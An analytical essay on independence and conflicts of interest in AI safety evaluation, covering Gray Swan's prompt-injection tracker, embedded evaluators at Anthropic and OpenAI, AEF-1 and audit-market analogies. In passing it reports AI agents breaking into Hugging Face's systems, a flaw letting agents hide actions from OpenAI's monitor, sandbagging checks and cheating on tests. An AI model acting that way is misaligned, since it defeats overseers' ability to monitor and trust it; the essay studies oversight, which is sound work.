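Gray Swan uses citations to sell its tests. It tells developers that its methodology is "built to be cited" and says it is cited as an outside evaluator more often than any other AI red-teaming partner. It also says its prompt-injection and agent tests are increasingly a standard across developers. Each citation in a system card helps a benchmark maker sell its next test, so it has a reason to build tests that developers will want to cite.

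This doesn't necessarily make the tests easy. Developers benefit more from quoting a hard test that their model leads than one that every model passes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 included Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, on which the model did far better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result may be accurate, but readers of system cards see the tests that developers chose to include, and developers have less reason to include a bad result.

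Selective reporting alone could make a developer's model look safer than its rivals. Suppose five developers have equally safe models, and each model's rank on each test is random. A developer that commissions ten unrelated tests has a probability of 1 − (4/5)^10, or about 89%, of coming first on at least one, and could truthfully publish that result. Real tests overlap and real models differ, so the real effect is presumably smaller, but a first place in a system card means little unless the reader knows how many tests the developer ran.

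Developers can also control how they present an outsider's work. The Future of Life Institute recorded one release for which the developer summarized the evaluator's key findings itself. Such a summary can be accurate and still leave out the finding a buyer would most want to know.

Gray Swan's tracker partly addresses selective quotation. Gray Swan says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result. If it does this consistently, a developer can't hide a bad score by leaving it out of a system card. But coverage is uneven, so the publisher still decides which tests to run on which models, and readers can't tell whether a result is missing because the test was unsuitable or because nobody ran it.

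Readers also have reason to check the figures in a vendor's advertising. Gray Swan tells developers that more than 15,000 red-teamers supply it with continuous data. Kahn also puts the contest community at about 15,000, but that figure is based on participation in its channel on Discord, a chat service. One set of figures on the tracker puts the number of people who attacked models at 4,508. That is still a large number, and the two counts may cover different periods, but people can join a chat channel without producing any test data.

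### What Gray Swan's independence policy has to settle

Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with the tracker's methodology. Such a policy has to specify who pays, who sees results first, who may object, and which customers the publisher discloses. The company's other public statements show why these terms need to be precise.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, but four developers sponsored the prizes in its October 2026 contest, and the tracker gets its attacks from contests of this kind. Both statements can be true if "public evaluations" means running the tests but not collecting the attacks. The sponsorship is disclosed, and four rival sponsors are less worrying than one, because each would object if another got special treatment. Still, a reader of Gray Swan's statement alone would not guess that the developers it scores help pay for the attacks.

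Early access to results has a legitimate use. A developer may notice that the tester ran its model with the wrong settings, and the tester can then correct the error before publication. Early access also gives the developer time to prepare a response or argue for a different way of counting. In private work, the customer sees the results first because it is paying for them. On a public scorecard, a fair rule would give every developer the same notice, whether or not it is a customer.

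The same goes for developers' objections. The public can look in the tracker's changelog for corrections made after publication, but earlier corrections leave no trace unless the publisher records them. A developer that pays the publisher for other work also has more leverage when it objects than one that doesn't, even if neither side mentions the other work.

Gray Swan's funding announcement named only a few of the company's more than 20 customers. With the full list and the date of each contract, an outsider could check whether a developer's scores improve after it becomes a customer, and whether they improve more on Gray Swan's tests than on other organizations' tests.

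The changelog for 2 December 2026, the day after the launch, includes a result for the Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label looks like a product name, and Gray Swan sells safety training for open-weight models such as this one. If the label refers to that training, the company built the test, helped to protect the model and then published the score. The ordinary version had the worst prompt-injection result reported at launch, so a large improvement would be an effective advertisement. It would also be useful to buyers, who want to know whether the protection works. The obvious remedy is to mark such results as the publisher's own and have somebody else repeat them.

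The other entry adds a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark. The one-line notice on the tracker's front page leaves out what Meta contributed. Paying for computing time would give Meta little influence over the scores, but helping to write the 25 scenarios would let it know in advance what the benchmark counts as cheating and give it a say in what the benchmark leaves out. Adding the credit was right, but it came too late for readers of the first day's coverage to consider it.

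Partners' influence is hard to see because its effect may be that some tests were never written. The tracker's list of benchmarks offers some reassurance because, according to Whitehead, it includes one for excessive token use. Developers usually charge by the token, a unit of text, so a model that uses too many costs its users money. A list drawn up to please developers would probably have left that benchmark out.

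Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, according to Datadog's *Zico Kolter*. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment in August of that year, a month before Gray Swan's first public contest. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he still chaired the committee in September 2026. Kolter therefore helps oversee the safety of models that a company he co-founded grades, and a good grade reflects well on his oversight.

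The tie is public, and it doesn't only create a reason to favor OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had formally promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations, and the head of the committee responsible has good reasons to want accurate bad news. OpenAI's models also don't come first on all of Gray Swan's tests, as the prompt-injection comparison with Claude Opus 5 shows. But disclosure only tells readers that a conflict exists. Recusal addresses the conflict by keeping a person out of decisions that affect another of their roles. When the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a former government adviser on AI standards, was joining its board, it added a note about his recusing himself because of his role as a senior technical advisor. The equivalent for the tracker would be a line stating whether Kolter takes any part in choosing, grading or publishing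 tests of OpenAI's models.

### What a reader can check in five minutes

None of these checks requires technical knowledge, and most need only the scorecard and the publisher's home page.

1. Open the publisher's list of products. If it sells guardrails, the overall level of danger may be overstated, and if it sells models, understated. The order of the models may be sound in either case.
2. Look for the publisher's own products, customers and partners among the models it scores. If it doesn't name its customers, the developers' announcements sometimes do.
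3. Find out what counts as an attempt and how many the attacker gets. Ignore any comparison between figures with different limits.
4. Check whether the publisher ran every model with filters on or every model with filters off. Where it mixed the two, the scores compare different kinds of product.
5. Look for an over-refusal score, such as the one that Knight and colleagues print in brackets, to spot a model that ranks well because it refuses too much.
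6. Look for a margin of error, or at least the number of test items. If the publisher gives neither, treat models with similar scores as tied.
7. Find the version number and the changelog before comparing scores from different months.
8. Search for the names of the founders and sponsors together with the names of the developers near the top. Kolter's two roles appear in a single short biography.
9. Decide which failure would do the most damage in the intended use, and see whether the scorecard tests for it. A school choosing a tutoring model would want to know how it responds to a pupil who mentions self-harm, and by Enkrypt AI's account Microsoft's ranking had no test for that.

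## The case for outside evaluators with inside access

Security companies score models mostly by sending them requests and grading the replies. Other specialists think this misses much of what determines whether a model is safe. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on every leading AI company to let independent evaluators work inside it. They want evaluators to examine the models, serious incidents, and how each company trains, deploys and oversees its systems.

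On this view, people should trust a test when the tester is an expert, can see what the developer sees, and works under written rules that keep the developer from controlling the conclusions. Most of these evaluators are nonprofits that don't sell guardrails. METR, the best known of them, accepts no payment for assessing the risks of AI companies' models.

Developers accept part of this argument. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists confidence in safety claims, independent methods and added expertise as possible benefits of outside assessments. However, the forum recommended these assessments only "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the decision to the developer.

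### What an evaluator can see from inside

If a model refuses every question about making a toxin, a tester outside the company can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answers. The difference matters because a jailbreak helps an attacker only if the model has the knowledge, in which case the safeguards are the only protection. A developer can help settle the question by giving evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no filters and hasn't been trained to refuse.

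A low score on a test of dangerous skills is similarly ambiguous, because a model that can't do a task and a model that fails it on purpose get the same score. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can help tell them apart. METR had access to these traces when it tested GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the traces helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI a list of questions that only the company's staff could answer, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

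Evaluators with inside access can also study models that nobody outside the company has used. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

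Some safeguards never reach the public, so scorecards cannot test them. For example, OpenAI runs a system that monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine it between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers found a weakness that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

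The Future of Life Institute (2026) argued in a paper on draft European rules that testing only through the public interface misses some large-scale risks. But access doesn't guarantee a useful result, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator with two weeks of inside access may learn less than an outsider who spends six months using a good test.

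### The terms for testing before release

Developers rarely let outsiders see an unreleased model without conditions. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the terms eight developers had set for testing one model each, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. The table shows the five developers for which it found outside testing.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Who controls publication |
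|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early and pre-release versions | Not given | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version | 2 to 3 weeks | OpenAI must approve findings from before release; evaluators are free to publish their own tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google DeepMind's staff write the reports |
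| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only version | More than 5 weeks | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only version | Not given | Evaluators, without approval once the model is out |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max.

Generous access for evaluators is a poor guide to how well a company manages risk. xAI reported some of the best access terms in the table, yet it got a failing grade in the institute's index the following year. It also didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders couldn't ask them whether the terms were as good in practice.

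All five developers fall short of the access described in Europe's code of practice for AI developers. The code's examples of adequate access include access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request, which can reveal things that its answers don't. None of the five reported sharing activations.

The timing of outside tests also matters. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in wide use within the company. That is early enough to protect customers, but too late for evaluators worried about what a model might do inside the developer's own systems. xAI and Z.ai reported that their outside tests were complete before broad internal use.

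Some of the secrecy protects the evaluator by keeping its test questions out of the developer's training data. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they do not log or keep evaluators' prompts or the model's replies, though Google DeepMind's evaluators sometimes agree to share them. OpenAI offered similar terms on request where technically feasible.

Company review before publication is harder to judge. A developer can fairly remove trade secrets, and most people would want it to remove details that could help someone make a weapon. But review also lets the developer remove embarrassing findings, and readers can't tell which kind of material it took out. Google DeepMind keeps the most control. It pays the outside testers for their time, then its own experts rate how serious the findings are and write them up. OpenAI shows evaluators its summary of their work so that they can correct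 factual errors, but OpenAI makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards.

An evaluator working under such terms can still publish an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic asked METR to review its February 2026 report on the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR later measured that acceleration itself.

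### What Anthropic and OpenAI pledged

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other incidents soon came to light. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

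Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR first. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information, or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

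Those terms appear to have been negotiated. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

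Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's day-to-day access, especially since Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. But Anthropic chose METR and no law obliges it to let METR stay, whereas a bank can't choose or remove its examiners.

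METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development, published on 5 November, shows how much redaction can weaken an outside evaluation. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also noted that the study had begun well before the embedding pledge and was separate from it.

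His argument is reasonable, and Anthropic did not suppress a headline that was awkward given its chief executive's call to slow down. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR. That is better than trusting Anthropic only if METR is more independent, so METR's own ties matter a great deal.

OpenAI took a narrower step later, signing agreements on 16 November with four organisations it calls embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI promised them "deep access" to models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

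| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what staff tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR proposed; a further study of monitoring is not yet settled |
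| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful, but they don't give assessors the kind of access employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. thezvi observed that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

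The rules about staff conversations matter because employees can tell an evaluator where to look. OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees. If someone who isn't on it contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If an employee on the list says, for example, that a team ignored a failed safety test, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

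That rule keeps rumours out of reports, and the right to disclose a refusal is a real protection. However, the employees with the most to report may not be on the list, and those who are not on it can speak only with the company's knowledge. In the weeks before the agreements, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an assessor.

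The earlier study of OpenAI's monitoring system had even weaker publication terms. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Both groups said they expected greater transparency next time. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is an improvement on these terms.

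### AEF-1, the evaluators' own rules

With no law setting the terms, evaluators have written some themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and a checklist. METR staff helped write it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists its subjects as the independence, access and transparency of evaluations.

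AEF-1 has two main requirements for independence. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes specific questions about these conflicts, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors. Evaluators must also disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in them. METR has included completed checklists in its reports.

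A published checklist is clearly better than most scorecards. Readers of an ordinary ranking have to look up the publisher's customers and investors themselves, while AEF-1 makes the evaluator responsible for disclosing such ties. But the evaluator fills in the checklist itself, so readers have to trust that it answers honestly and that the checklist includes the right questions.

The forum's open letter of September 2026 sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. Developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or tie their pay to their findings. The evaluators should keep full editorial control and publish their methods, their findings, and the nature of their access. The forum also asks each company to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This would make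 it harder for a company to rely on one friendly evaluator.

Gray Swan would probably fail the condition on other business, because it sells developers attack data as well as tests. Anthropic has adopted similar criteria for its own evaluators. They may not, for example, hold shares in the company or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

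### Are the evaluators independent?

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's members are much less independent than they claim. In a post on 28 November 2026, he argued that they have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, those billionaires' charitable foundations, and people who move between developers and evaluators. Some people involved in the forum responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), posted five days later, argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

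His best example is the question about employment, which covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals have long asked about recent ties. *PNAS*, for instance, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman describes three evaluators with ties to the companies they evaluated. One member of the METR team that studied Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his recent employment at OpenAI. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o.

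The standard is also weak on competitors. It bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the assessor but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so, though a rival may have just as much to gain from the result. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

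He adds that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that no question on the checklist would reveal shares held by an evaluator's sister. AEF-1 also cannot address the fear of losing future access. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may never be invited back, which could matter more than money to an organisation whose reputation depends on access to these companies. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but developers give it access and free use of their models.

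These criticisms are mostly right about the rules. They are weaker evidence that anyone has bent a result, since Bak-Coleman's cases show ties but not biased findings. His source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR disclosed something the checklist hadn't asked about. METR also criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and received employee-level access in October, which counts against the idea that fear of losing access controls what it publishes. However, METR is famous and would be hard to replace, so a smaller evaluator might not take the same risk.

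Some movement of staff between developers and evaluators is hard to avoid, because few people outside the developers understand how they train their models. An evaluator that refused to hire former employees would know less about what to look for. A former employee may also judge their old employer more harshly than a stranger would. But these are reasons to disclose past jobs rather than leave them off the form. The forum could add two questions to the form, one about employment and consulting in the past four years and one about current job talks. Evaluators could also remove anyone in job talks with a developer from the team that assesses it.

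A developer's power to choose its evaluator is harder to fix with a form. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Outside experts raised a similar concern with Reuters, since Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. A developer doesn't need to pressure an evaluator if it can invite one that is interested in other questions. The narrow scopes OpenAI sets for evaluations have a similar effect. METR asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example, but was given a training run to analyse instead. Even if METR reports its findings on that run honestly, readers may still learn nothing about the incidents.

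Funding is a related problem. Charitable donors have paid for much of this work, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less financially dependent on the developers they evaluate. That is worth doing if payment affects findings, and experiments with auditors in other industries can help show whether it does.

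Even a perfectly independent evaluator has to work with immature methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both AI companies and outside evaluators acknowledged that current methods fall far short of ensuring that AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very hard to make sure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, called the evaluation of whole systems and groups of agents "a mess" because each added component makes the results vary more.

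Inside access can give evaluators records of how a model behaved during training or while doing real work for the company, so they depend less on building realistic tests. METR will get records from the training run at OpenAI. But evaluators can't tell from such records how a model will behave with millions of strangers, or what the next model will do.

### Do companies act on the findings?

An evaluation makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of such action in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports on leading AI models published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings as adverse, meaning that the findings concerned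 an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a public statement in which the company credited the finding and described a specific and proportionate fix, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard. They found none in 154 cases, or 86%. They also documented effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

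The 86% of findings without a documented response includes any that developers fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Developers have ordinary reasons for silence, since describing a fix can help attackers and crediting a critic can help people suing the company. The true share of findings that led to action is therefore probably higher than the documented 14%. For it to reach half, companies would have to have acted on about 65 of the other 154 findings without a documented response, which is possible, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

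The sample may also be unrepresentative because it includes only published findings. Developers may well be most likely to fix problems that evaluators report privately before release, but confidentiality terms can also hide findings that nobody acted on, so the direction of the error is unclear. The sample also mixes many kinds of evaluators, so the 86% isn't a rate for those with inside access, who may find it easier to get a developer's attention.

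Still, the study identifies a gap in the case for embedded evaluators. A company could meet all the conditions on independence and publication described above, receive an accurate and damning report, and change nothing. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for how companies respond to findings, fix problems and let someone verify the fixes. When METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI, the company told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use, but neither group had verified this.

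## Does the result depend on who pays the evaluator?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether AI safety scores depend on who pays the evaluator. Economists have run one on pollution audits and found a large effect.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, much as a developer chooses and pays a tester before releasing a model. The safeguards were strict on paper. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But audits often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors were presumably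 not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly chose about half of them for two years of audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
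2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants reported paying 24,000 on average.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' readings earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For dust and soot from boilers, the auditors reported that 7% of the plants were over the legal limit, while 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. The auditors placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. An auditor inventing a number has good reason to choose one that passes but isn't suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

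The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms signing up. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

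This is strong evidence that how an audit market is set up can change what auditors report. It is weaker evidence about payment alone, because the researchers introduced several changes together. Plants under the new rules no longer paid or chose their auditors, and engineers checked the auditors' work. The checking and the bonuses seem to have mattered too. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants that still paid them, though the researchers call this evidence tentative. A developer that hires its own tester but lets an outsider repeat a fifth of the tests might therefore get much of the benefit.

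AI evaluators differ from Gujarat's auditors in two ways. Gujarat's rules fix the pollutants and the limits, so an auditor who wanted to please a plant had to report a false number. An AI evaluator can please a developer by choosing an easier test and reporting the result accurately, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal that. But a plant could lose its electricity over a bad report. Developers rarely face anything so serious, so they probably put less pressure on their evaluators.

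### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies are in some ways a closer comparison. They have reputations to protect, and judging how likely a borrower is to repay leaves much more room for discretion than a chimney reading does.

Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds for its ratings in 1970. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it began charging issuers too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched, then rose until the difference disappeared.

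The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This cut the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Since Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general change in the bond market can't explain the increase.

When S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers, it raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, as measured by higher expected fees or weaker credit, according to Jiang and colleagues. The switch wasn't randomly assigned, and higher ratings aren't necessarily worse, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying. But if it was correcting that mistake, it should have raised ratings across the board, so it is likely that the issuers' money influenced them.

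The effect was much smaller at the rating agencies than in Gujarat, where auditors appear to have made up many of their readings. The better-known AI evaluators are probably more like the rating agencies, since other people test the same models and a scandal would do them a lot of harm. A bias of a fifth of a category could change the order of two models with break rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, but it would not make a model that fails most of the time look safe.

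Charging the users of the ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings tended to favour the interests of their investor clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it is a reason not to assume that a scorecard funded by corporate buyers would be neutral. For example, a company that has already bought a guardrail may prefer results showing that it needed one.

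### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about fairness in AI rankings concerns access. Chatbot Arena ranks models by popularity. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the operator turns the votes into a score. The ranking doesn't measure safety, but developers advertise their places on it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found no private versions from academic groups, and inferred that only certain developers knew they could test privately.

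Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every score is measured honestly. Each score is the model's true level plus some luck, and the highest score probably includes good luck. If two or more versions are equally good, the highest of their scores will, on average, be above their true level.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. This supports their argument, because a developer who could keep only the higher score would benefit from luck. With margins this large, the higher score of two identical copies would be about 6 points above the model's true level on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 21 points above it.

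The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 versions in a simulation adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50, so neither figure is reliable. They also never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could show that Meta could have picked a lucky score, but not how much it gained.

The operator, LMArena, disputed several of the findings. According to The Decoder, it said it tries to meet every developer's request for testing and denied that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage. LMArena wrote in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this improves the service for users. It also said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases.

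The programmer Simon Willison found that last answer disappointing, because developers could still try dozens of versions and keep the losing scores secret. I think the operator has a partial defence. If the winning version really is better and the developer releases it, it deserves some of its higher score. New votes after release would also gradually reduce the part due to luck. But readers can't judge how much of the score is still luck unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

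Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. To measure the benefit of this data, they trained versions of a model on different amounts of it. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited.

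This is relevant to Gray Swan, which sells developers attacks from the same contests that supply its public tracker. Practising on attacks may carry over to new situations better or worse than practising on chat questions. But the experiment shows that access to similar material can double a score while improving performance elsewhere only a little.

Several of the critics had an interest of their own because they worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They disclosed this, and their co-authors included researchers from Princeton, Stanford and MIT. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, has since tightened its rules, and under the policy it updated in September 2025, it publicly logs every change to its method.

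### FrontierMath and Scale AI

The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, involved funding from OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024 and kept most of the problems private so that developers couldn't train on them. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

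Epoch later acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Epoch said its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership sooner, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. OpenAI had announced a higher score, but for a different version of the model and possibly with more computing time, so the gap doesn't prove cheating.

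OpenAI announced a record score on a test it had paid for and could see much of, and for several weeks readers didn't know about the funding or the access. OpenAI could have trained its model on the problems or used them to decide what to work on, but there is no public evidence that it did either. A separate score on the problems held back from OpenAI would be the most direct way to find out.

Keeping test items private doesn't protect a benchmark if the people training the tested models can see them. Nvidia helped Gray Swan build most of the tracker's benchmarks, so readers would need to know whether the people who train Nvidia's models could see the items.

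In June 2025, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Scale continued to publish safety leaderboards that include Meta's models.

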